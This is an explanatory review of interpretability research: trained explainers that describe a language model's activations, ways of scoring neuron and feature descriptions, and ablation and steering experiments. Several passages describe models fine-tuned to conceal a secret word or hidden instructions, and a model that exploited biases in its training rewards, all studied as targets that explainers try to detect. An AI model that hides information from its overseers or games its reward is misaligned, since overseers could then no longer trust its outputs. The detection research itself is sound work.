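The explainer may not need full retraining. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* trains only a lightweight adapter on pairs of vectors and labels, which takes about ten GPU-hours for a model with 70 billion parameters. The descriptions improved steadily with model size, up to 72 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The adapters also worked on whole activations, even though each training vector represented a single concept.

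### Answering questions about activations

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains an explainer to answer questions about whole activations. Each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, a commercial language model first writes an instruction for the subject network, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about it. The subject network processes the instruction, and the explainer learns to answer the questions from the resulting activations. Because the answers come from the instruction, nobody has to interpret the activations by hand.

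Karvonen and colleagues broadened the training and called the resulting explainers activation oracles. They used about a million examples of three kinds:

- LatentQA's questions about instructions;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive;
- predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations the oracle receives.

Any text can supply examples of the third kind. Adding it improved most results even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

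The hardest tests used copies of a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal information. In one test, the model gives hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks at a model's internals. In another test, about hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. The first comparison depends heavily on which activations the oracle receives. An oracle trained only on LatentQA's data improved from 4% to 22% on the secret words when it received the activation of one well-chosen token instead of the whole sequence.

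Karvonen and colleagues also tried adding descriptions of SAE features to the training data, but the results were mixed, so they left the descriptions out. A model that reads whole activations well may therefore not explain individual units well. They also warn that their oracles often give wrong answers and don't indicate uncertainty.

### Turning an activation into text and back

LatentQA needs questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, instead train two models together in what they call a natural language autoencoder. A verbalizer turns a whole activation h into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training minimizes the average squared distance between h and ĥ. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

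FVE = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation)

If the two errors are 0.3 and 0.9, the FVE is 0.67.

Both models start as copies of the subject network. Before joint training, they are trained on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Without this step, some runs produced garbled text that still allowed good reconstruction. Training on the summaries alone gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbalizer for texts from which the reconstructor can recover the activations, raises it to 0.6–0.8.

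Researchers can use the descriptions to change a model's output. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 ended the second with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited that text, changing the rabbit to a mouse and adjusting related words, then reconstructed activations from both versions. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts.

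The method requires a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each description is about 500 tokens long.

Successful reconstruction also doesn't prove that a description is true. If the verbalizer wrote "Korean" whenever an activation represented Russian, and "Russian" whenever it represented Korean, the reconstructor could learn the swap and recover every activation from a false description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general point that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear classifiers were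 still better at determining what the activations represented.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the text. These checks would not detect the swap, because a paraphrase would keep the word "Korean". Starting training from sensible summaries makes such a swap unlikely, but the training objective does not rule it out.

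### Does the explainer read, guess or invent?

An explainer might answer correctly by recovering the subject network's input from the activation and then using its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), using questions that earlier studies had treated as evidence, such as which currency a country uses. On average, an explainer trained with LatentQA answered 64% of the questions correctly from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Patchscopes answered 38% correctly. An ordinary copy of the model that saw only the text also got 64%. These questions therefore can't show whether an explainer reveals anything beyond the input.

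They then fine-tuned the subject network on facts about invented people, which the explainer didn't know. When the attributes were invented as well, both methods scored zero. In the reverse experiment, only the explainer had learned the facts. It still attributed them to the subject network, with accuracies of 12–50% depending on the method and attribute.

Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt a version of this test with real foods, sports and other attributes assigned to the people at random. Their oracles scored about 14% for the openly available models, compared with 5% without training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had never seen the facts, so broader training does seem to let them read some information from the activations, though they missed most of it. Part of the reason may be that the fine-tuned models had not learned the facts reliably. These models answered more than 80%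 of open questions about the facts correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions.

A natural language autoencoder's descriptions may reflect what its verbalizer already knew rather than what the activations contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to help audit a model they knew exploited biases in its training rewards. The descriptions sometimes named the fictional study from which the model had learned about those biases. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so it may have known about the study from its own weights. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides a cleaner test. It applies verbalizers trained on ordinary models to copies of those models later fine-tuned to conceal a word. The descriptions stated the word at 14–27% of positions. The verbalizers couldn't have known the word beforehand, although hints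 in the conversation might have given it away.

Even a verbalizer that reads the activation can add things that aren't there. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, descriptions often made false claims about the input. A description of a text on Korean history might name a chronicle the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this is a weak test of any single claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise treats faithfulness as a property of individual claims rather than whole descriptions.

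It is unclear whether more training leads to more invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant during training in Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. The paper limits this increase by using a reconstructor that models the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of guessing one. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model to reconstruct the source text and another to answer questions about it. A user can inspect the reconstructed text, but because the method recovers the input, it reveals little about what the subject network adds to it.

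An explainer that receives only a feature's vector has no source text to recover, but it can still produce stock phrases. The adapters in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* give generic descriptions, typical of their training labels, even for a vector of zeros. A simple control is to check whether the description from the real vector predicts activations better than a generic one does.

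Predictions about effects need a stricter control. Li, Guo and colleagues also trained explainers to predict what happens when part of an activation for "Paris is the capital of" replaces the corresponding part for "Rome is the capital of". Given the sentence and the inserted vector, the explainer had to predict whether and how the answer would change. Qwen3-8B predicted its own outputs exactly in 64% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's in 54%. But a version of Qwen trained without the vector reached 60%. Most of Qwen's accuracy, and more than half of its lead over Llama, therefore came from predicting how it tends to answer such prompts.

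## How are descriptions scored, and can the scores be trusted?

Researchers score descriptions in so many ways that numbers from different studies are rarely comparable. Most tests, though, compare two lists, one of the unit's activation on each input and one of how well each input fits the description, and measure how closely they agree. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits evaluations from 19 studies into this scheme. The tests differ in who or what judges whether an input fits, which inputs they include, and how they turn the two lists into one score. Because many units are active on very few inputs, the choice of inputs and the formula for the score can determine which description looks best.

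### Precision, recall and rare activations

Suppose a unit fires on 100 of 10,000 excerpts, meaning that its activation exceeds some threshold. A description's recall is the share of these 100 excerpts that it matches. Its precision is the share of matching excerpts on which the unit fires. A broad description that matches 1,000 excerpts, including all 100 on which the unit fires, has 100% recall but 10% precision. If a narrow description matches only 50 excerpts and the unit fires on all of them, its precision is 100% but its recall is 50%.

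| | Broad description | Narrow description |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100/100 = 100% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Precision | 100/1,000 = 10% | 50/50 = 100% |
| Non-firing excerpts that don't match | 9,000/9,900 = 91% | 9,900/9,900 = 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 95% | 75% |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.30 | 0.71 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-firing excerpts that don't match the description. It scores the broad description far higher than the narrow one, although the unit fires on only one in ten of the excerpts that match the broad description. The 900 false alarms barely lower the score because there are 9,900 non-firing excerpts. F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the correlation both score the narrow description higher.

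Which description is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone who sees the unit fire and wants to know what the text contains needs high recall, and the narrow description would mislead them half the time. Predicting whether the unit will fire on a given text requires high precision, and the unit does not fire on nine out of ten texts that match the broad description.

The false alarms are even harder to notice if a test uses equal numbers of firing and non-firing excerpts. With 100 of each, the broad description would match all the firing excerpts and about 9 of the others, so its precision would seem to be 92%. Weighting the excerpts corrects this. Each non-firing excerpt in the sample represents 99 in the full set, so the 9 false alarms count as about 900, and the precision is again 10%.

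Even the corrected figure is imprecise when the sample is small. A description that produces no false alarms on 100 non-firing excerpts could still plausibly match up to 3% of all non-firing excerpts. At 3%, it would produce about 300 false alarms in the full set, and its precision would be only 25%.

### Detection and fuzzing

The simulation score takes a lot of compute because it requires a predicted activation for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses yes-or-no questions to score descriptions of SAE features. In detection, a language model uses the description to predict whether an excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, the model uses the description to predict whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature.

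A description can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Suppose a feature is active on "the" only in legal texts, and its description is "the word 'the'". In fuzzing, the marks fall on "the" in excerpts where the feature fires and mostly on other words in the rest, so the model gets nearly every answer right. In detection, the model can do little better than guess, because almost any English excerpt contains "the". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

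Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each with Llama 3.1 70B would cost an estimated $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. That form needs token probabilities, which the providers of leading commercial models don't reveal. Without them, the scorer has to simulate one token at a time, which would cost an estimated $18,700 with Llama and $219,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

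The cheaper scores, fuzzing and detection, matched human judgement about as well as simulation did. People rated 81 descriptions against about 700 excerpts on a four-point scale, where the lowest rating meant the description was unrelated to the text and the highest meant it fully explained the active tokens. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two other new scores did worse. Surprisal, which measures how much a description helps a language model predict the text, reached 0.34. Embedding similarity, which compares the meaning of the description with that of the excerpt, reached 0.32, but it costs only about $50 per 100,000 features. The rating scale seems to suit only excerpts on which the feature is active, so we can probably learn little about false alarms from these correlations.

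To compare ways of writing descriptions, Paulo and colleagues scored each feature's description on 100 excerpts that activated the feature and 100 that did not. They drew the activating excerpts equally from ten bands, from the weakest activations to the strongest. Descriptions written only from top-activating examples were specific but often failed to cover weaker activations, a problem that testing only on top-activating examples would have hidden. Descriptions written from the whole range covered more, but some were too vague to be useful.

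Detection uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts, which makes its accuracy the same as balanced accuracy. It can therefore give a high score to a description that is much too broad.

### Scoring a feature's effects

Paulo and colleagues also proposed a score for descriptions of what a feature does to the output. In intervention scoring, the subject network continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature's activation changed. A scorer model then estimates how probable the description is in light of each text:

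intervention score = average of [log p(description | changed text) − log p(description | normal text)]

If the scorer gives "words about reputation" a probability of 0.02 after the changed text and 0.005 after the normal one, that pair contributes log(0.02/0.005) = log 4 ≈ 1.39. A strong enough intervention can force the same output for every prompt, which makes its effect easy to describe. The researchers therefore compare features only at equal strength, measured by how much the intervention shifts the network's next-token probabilities.

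In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features scored higher than features of an untrained SAE, and higher than real features with randomly assigned descriptions. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One feature made the model write words about reputation, but the description of its inputs had a detection score of only 0.6, where guessing gives about 0.5. A poor detection score may therefore mean that a feature is easier to describe by its effects than by its inputs.

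### Scores on newly generated inputs

A test can also use generated inputs. CoSy, which Kopf, Bommer and colleagues introduced in 2024 for image networks, gives the description to an image generator and compares the unit's activations on the generated images with its activations on ordinary images. It reports either the difference between the two average activations or an AUC, the kind of score PRISM uses for texts.

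One advantage of new images is that the explainer model cannot have seen them, but they mostly test precision. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on dogs and cats. If the description is only "dog", the generator produces only pictures of dogs. These all activate the neuron, so the test doesn't reveal that it also responds to cats. The test also wrongly treats every image in the ordinary set as having no dog, when some of them do.

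To measure recall, researchers must start from inputs that activate the unit and check whether the description covers them. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining generated inputs with existing ones, as a study of GPT-2 XL had already done.

### The best-rated descriptions of GPT-2 XL

That study, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the descriptions that looked best under the simulation score. The researchers randomly chose 300 neurons from about 1,700 whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. (OpenAI had put the number at slightly more than 1,000.)

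To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each one in a sentence. They checked whether the neuron was active on it. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and removed the rest.

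The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. When they were paired with random neurons, the F1 was zero, so the descriptions contained some information about their own neurons. But errors were common, and some were odd. The neuron described as "reflexive pronouns" was active on "themselves" in one sentence but not on "herself" in another. The neuron described as "days of the week" missed a "Thursday" and was active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

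The researchers counted any activation above zero as firing. This makes high recall hard, because GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from strong activations and had little chance to describe the weak ones. But it makes high precision easier, since even a faint response to a matching word counts as a success. The precision of 0.64 is therefore more worrying than the recall figure.

A poor description can get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test uses five top-activating excerpts, which all contain "2000", and five random ones, so the mistake will normally show up only if "2001" appears in a random excerpt. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%, and in the other 99.5% of cases the description can get a perfect score. Deliberately testing the neuron on each year that matches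 the description would reveal the error.

Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. This is weaker evidence against the simulation score than it seems, because all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship is hard to detect over such a narrow range.

The researchers also tested whether the neurons had the effects their descriptions suggest. For example, given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer "2024". If a neuron carries the year the model uses, replacing its activation with the value it takes when the year is 2000 should change the answer to "2001".

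They built tasks of this kind for several common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together accounted for 27% of all descriptions. For each task they replaced the activations of a growing share of the neurons, chosen by how well GPT-4's description for the concept had scored, by how closely the neuron's activation followed the relevant words, or at random.

On most tasks, replacing the neurons chosen by description changed the answer about as often as replacing random ones. Only descriptions about numbers did better than chance. The neurons chosen by activation had far stronger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. So neurons with the right effects existed, but the descriptions were poor at identifying them.

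Each description could still be right about its own neuron. The researchers never found a task on which replacing a single neuron changed the answer, and the groups with strong effects contained hundreds of neurons. When so many neurons share a computation, one of them may have little effect even if its description is accurate. The method that produced the descriptions also considered only inputs, as OpenAI had acknowledged. The researchers add that a neuron might matter for some task they did not try, and that their results may not extend to newer architectures.

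They also doubt that ordinary language is precise enough. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes cheese or lasagne. They suggest using a formal language instead, such as a programming language. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, have since described features in a structured language. Their descriptions were as accurate as free text, and more concise and consistent. This suggests that free text isn't necessary, but also that more precise wording doesn't by itself make a description more accurate.

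### Putting the scores themselves to the test

A description can get an excellent result on one score and a mediocre one on another, so the scores themselves need to be tested. Oikarinen and colleagues start from the correct description of a unit, make it worse in a known way, and check whether the score drops. Their missing labels test removes half of the matching inputs at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. Their extra labels test adds random inputs until the number of matches doubles, which imitates one that is too broad.

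Suppose again that a unit fires on 100 of 10,000 excerpts, and a description matches exactly those 100. Adding 100 wrong matches lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67, but balanced accuracy only from 100% to 99.5%. If the unit fires on just 10 excerpts, adding 10 wrong matches lowers F1 by the same amount, but balanced accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. The rarer the activations, the less balanced accuracy differs between a perfect description and one with half its matches wrong.

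To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in every test. The tests covered real units in image and language networks, and simulated ones that fired on anything from about half of the inputs to 1 in 10,000. The table gives the share of real units for which each score fell, for 14 of the 18 scores:

| Score | Description too narrow | Description too broad | Passed? |
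|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, unbiased sample of inputs | 99% | 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no |
| AUC, firing against non-firing inputs | 95% | 59% | no |
| Correlation, top-activating and random inputs | 88% | 60% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
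| AUC, matching against non-matching inputs | 53% | 100% | no |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | no |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Like the other scores that passed, it falls noticeably when a description gets worse, no matter how rarely the unit fires. Plain accuracy failed because it depends mostly on the many inputs that neither match the description nor activate the unit. Recall can't detect a description that is too broad, because adding matches never lowers it.

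The simulation score is a correlation, which passed on an unbiased sample of inputs but failed when half of the inputs were top-activating, as in Bills and colleagues' test. Such a sample contains few opportunities for false alarms. This helps explain how the descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons could have high simulation scores but a modest F1. Choi and colleagues scored their descriptions of Llama neurons on a similar sample, in which 20 of 25 excerpts were top-activating.

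Both scores that CoSy reports failed on descriptions that were too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues accept that these scores suit generated inputs, because the scores change little when some of the ordinary images happen to contain the concept. But they advise against relying on these scores alone. They give the same advice about recall, which is roughly what most human studies measure, since raters usually see only top-activating inputs. They knew of no human study that used a score that passes.

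A further experiment measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, using units with a known meaning, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. Recall reached only 0.67, and correlation computed on top-activating and random inputs was 0.66. Units in the last layer may differ from other hidden units, so this ranking of the scores is less certain than the results of the sanity checks.

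Passing the checks doesn't prove that a score is good. Cosine similarity passed, for example, but it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. The checks also cover only descriptions of inputs. The scores that passed are more expensive to compute, because a person or model must judge whether the description fits a wide range of mostly unrelated inputs. Including extra top-activating inputs saves money, and does no harm if the researcher then weights the inputs correctly.

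### Features of random networks

Even an accurate score may not show whether an SAE has found something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The scores did not distinguish these models' features from those of trained models.

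They used Pythia, a family of openly available models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions: the models before training, models with all their weights randomized, and models with everything randomized except the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing.

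In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores were further apart in the smallest models. This fits a 2023 result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones.

Looking at the features helps explain the high scores. One feature of an untrained model responds to the word "papers", and another to "trainers". A random network still gives a token the same starting vector each time it appears, and its later layers seem to preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find it. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence, the scores fell to near chance.

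This result shows that a high average score is not enough evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. It doesn't show that fuzzing gives wrong answers, since the descriptions of these features may be accurate. The scores also didn't reflect the quality of the SAE. In a one-billion-parameter model, a very small SAE reconstructed activations much worse than the standard one, but its descriptions scored about the same.

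Heap and colleagues found that a different measure, the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, did separate the trained models from the random ones. Entropy is zero if a feature is active on a single token and rises as its activation spreads over more of them. Activation spread evenly over eight tokens, for example, has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In the trained models, average entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and a high score, while features in the random models tended to activate on only one or a few tokens, even in late layers.

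They call entropy only an indirect measure of how abstract a feature is. They tested one family of models on one main dataset, and they do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models. They recommend routinely running the same analysis on a random network for comparison.

### Scoring a description without reading it

A scorer should need the description to do well, but some test data let it do well without one. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random SAE features of GPT-2 Small. The excerpts that activate a feature are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the activation is strongest on the ninth token, the middle one. The marks in these excerpts therefore nearly always include the ninth token, while those in the other excerpts almost never do.

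Chen wrote a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. A rule that only counts marks reached 0.969, because the non-activating excerpts contain more marks on average (3.6) than the activating ones (1.9).

Other data have different giveaways:

- In the current version of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, every non-activating excerpt has a mark at the same position. A rule that checks this position reached 0.978.
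- OpenAI's test data for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. Predicting activity throughout those five, and nowhere else, gave a correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons. GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160.

In Delphi, the explainer model had already seen 10 of the 50 activating test excerpts for each feature, which could also raise scores.

The scorers may not have used the shortcuts available to them. GPT-4 could not have used the order of the excerpts, because it never saw that order. For each of three scorers, Chen looked at the 16 Neuronpedia items where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. Each scorer got 14 or 15 right, so they did not seem to be following the rule. It is less clear whether they counted marks, because they tended to do better on features where the counting rule also did better.

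The risk is greater for a scorer trained on such data. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens in the stored excerpts activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on new features, and 0.438 (83% as much) when trained without any descriptions. Fine-tuned simulators such as Choi and colleagues' could have a similar weakness, but this experiment did not include theirs.

To remove the position cue, Chen cut excerpts from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. For the same 49 features, Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, averaged a simulation score of 0.331 on these excerpts and 0.478 on the stored ones. The two sets also differ in excerpt length and share of non-activating text, so the cue may not explain the whole drop. The features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Comparisons between features may therefore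 be more reliable than the scores themselves, but this test used only one scorer and one SAE, and Chen warns that it might have missed a partial change in the order.

One weakness of the Neuronpedia result is that the site doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in the non-activating excerpts were actually at random positions, the middle-token rule would score about 0.88, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically significant. The counting rule doesn't depend on these positions.

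Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the best score a rule can get on the same items without the description. Another useful control is to give the scorer the wrong descriptions. On the excerpts without the position cue, shuffling the descriptions lowered Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and an open 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models evidently used the descriptions.

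## What happens when a unit is switched off or turned up?

Most of the scores in the last section test whether a description predicts a unit's activation. To find out what the unit does, researchers change its activation and watch the network's output. Ablation removes the information in the activation by replacing it with another value. Steering sets the activation to a value chosen to push the output in a certain direction. Both can show that a unit matters to a behaviour, but ablation can miss units when others take over their role. Neither is enough to show that a unit's label is right.

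### Choosing a replacement value

Researchers usually define the effect of an ablation as a change in the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are:

effect = loss with the replaced activation − loss with the original activation

For a language model, the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If an ablation lowers the probability of the correct next word from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss rises by log 2 ≈ 0.69. To study one behaviour, researchers can instead measure the change in task accuracy or in the score of a particular word.

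There are three common replacement values:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a dataset.
- Resampling ablation uses the unit's activation on some other input, the donor.

The choice of replacement value matters because the rest of the network was trained with the unit's usual activations. Suppose unit a has an activation of 4 on every input, and a later neuron computes ReLU(x + a − 4), where x depends on the input. When x is 3, the later neuron's activation is 3. Setting a to zero changes this to ReLU(−1) = 0, so zero ablation makes a look important, even though a never varies and so can't carry any information about the input. The drop occurs because the later neuron never received a value of zero from a in training. Mean ablation would leave a at 4 and change nothing.

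Setting a unit to its average activation can also give it a value it never normally takes. For example, a unit that is 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth has an average of 1. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting units to their average harmed their networks more than setting them to zero, so they used zero.

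Resampling gives a unit the value it had on another input, but that value may not fit the rest of the current input. If the value comes from a text about Paris and the current text is about Rome, the network can end up with a combination of activations that no real text would produce.

Researchers steer a unit by fixing its activation at a chosen value or multiplying it by a factor. Multiplying has no effect when the activation is zero, whereas fixing the value can activate the unit on inputs where it would normally be inactive. An effect that appears only when the activation is far outside its normal range is weak evidence of what the unit ordinarily does.

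### When another unit can take over

Suppose a small network has two units, a and b, which both equal the input x, and its output is the larger of the two. For x = 7:

| Intervention | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Set a to 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Set b to 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set a to 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |

Suppose two units, a and b, each carry everything the network needs. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both makes the network fail. A researcher who tested them one at a time might therefore conclude that neither matters. Increasing a's activation reveals an influence that removing a alone missed.

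Units can also be removed in groups, but there are too many groups to test them all. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and over 22 million sets of three. Training can also encourage networks to store the same information in several units. Dropout, for example, switches off random units at each training step, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could become robust to this by copying one unit's information to several others.

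### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found an early example of a single unit that could steer a language model. They trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews without labelling the reviews as favourable or unfavourable, but one of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment. A threshold on this unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

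Radford and colleagues infer that this one unit holds almost all the network's information about sentiment. The two figures don't establish that, because other units could hold the same information, as a and b do above.

The researchers then fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. With the unit at 1, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!" With the unit at −1, it produced "A waste of time and money", although some of the negative reviews still contained praise. These samples make it very plausible that the unit influences sentiment, but they don't show how often the method works or what fixing a different unit would do.

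### Do selective units matter more?

A unit that responds to only one class of image is easy to explain, but it may not be important. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a measure of selectivity:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and r is its average on all other classes. If a unit averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else, its selectivity is 0.8.

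Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured how much the loss rose. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Networks that did well on new images also tended to withstand the removal of units better. They concluded that a network may not need selective units to perform well. If so, researchers who explain the most readable units may overlook units that matter more to performance.

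Removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing the average. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from a network trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss on one lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

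Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but they found that it predicted the damage to the worst-affected class well. Removing the five most damaging units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect. Part of that gap was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen the five units for the damage their removal caused.

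*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that an experiment removing units in groups found selectivity mildly beneficial, although removing single units had not. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that ablation shows what a trained network relies on, but not whether it had to learn to work that way. They therefore discouraged selectivity during training to see whether networks could do without it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity is important for learning early in training.

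### Removing what a class depends on

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) set each of the 512 units in a scene classifier's last convolutional layer to zero and, for each class, ranked the units by how much accuracy fell. They reduced the selection problem by ranking the units on one set of images and measuring the loss of accuracy on another. The four most important units for "ski resort" had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree.

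| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the 20 units most important for recognizing ski resorts, the network could barely recognize them but did almost as well as before on scenes in general. With only those 20, it still recognized most ski resorts but almost nothing else. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. This is strong evidence that small groups of units have specialized roles. The comparison is with the 492 least important units rather than random ones, but those 492 make up nearly the whole layer.

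Bau and colleagues also studied networks that generate pictures. A "tree unit" in such a network is active where a tree will appear. Switching off 20 tree units in a network that draws churches removed more than half of the tree area, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units could turn a window into a door, but it didn't produce a door in the sky or on a tree. Later layers evidently take the surroundings into account, so a unit's effect depends on what else is active.

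### From knowledge neurons to hallucination neurons

Dai and colleagues argued in 2022 that a few neurons in a language model could store a single fact, and called them knowledge neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, describe these as neurons whose suppression prevents the model from expressing a particular fact. Niu and colleagues disputed the idea in 2024. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, summarize the doubt by saying that the interventions may work through more diffuse mechanisms and not locate knowledge at all.

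Suppose suppressing a neuron stops a model from completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The neuron might help to store the fact, or it might just make the word "Paris" more likely in many contexts. If it helps to store the fact, suppressing it should also harm answers that depend on the fact but don't contain the word, such as the name of the country whose capital is Paris. If it only promotes the word, suppressing it should also affect unrelated sentences about Paris.

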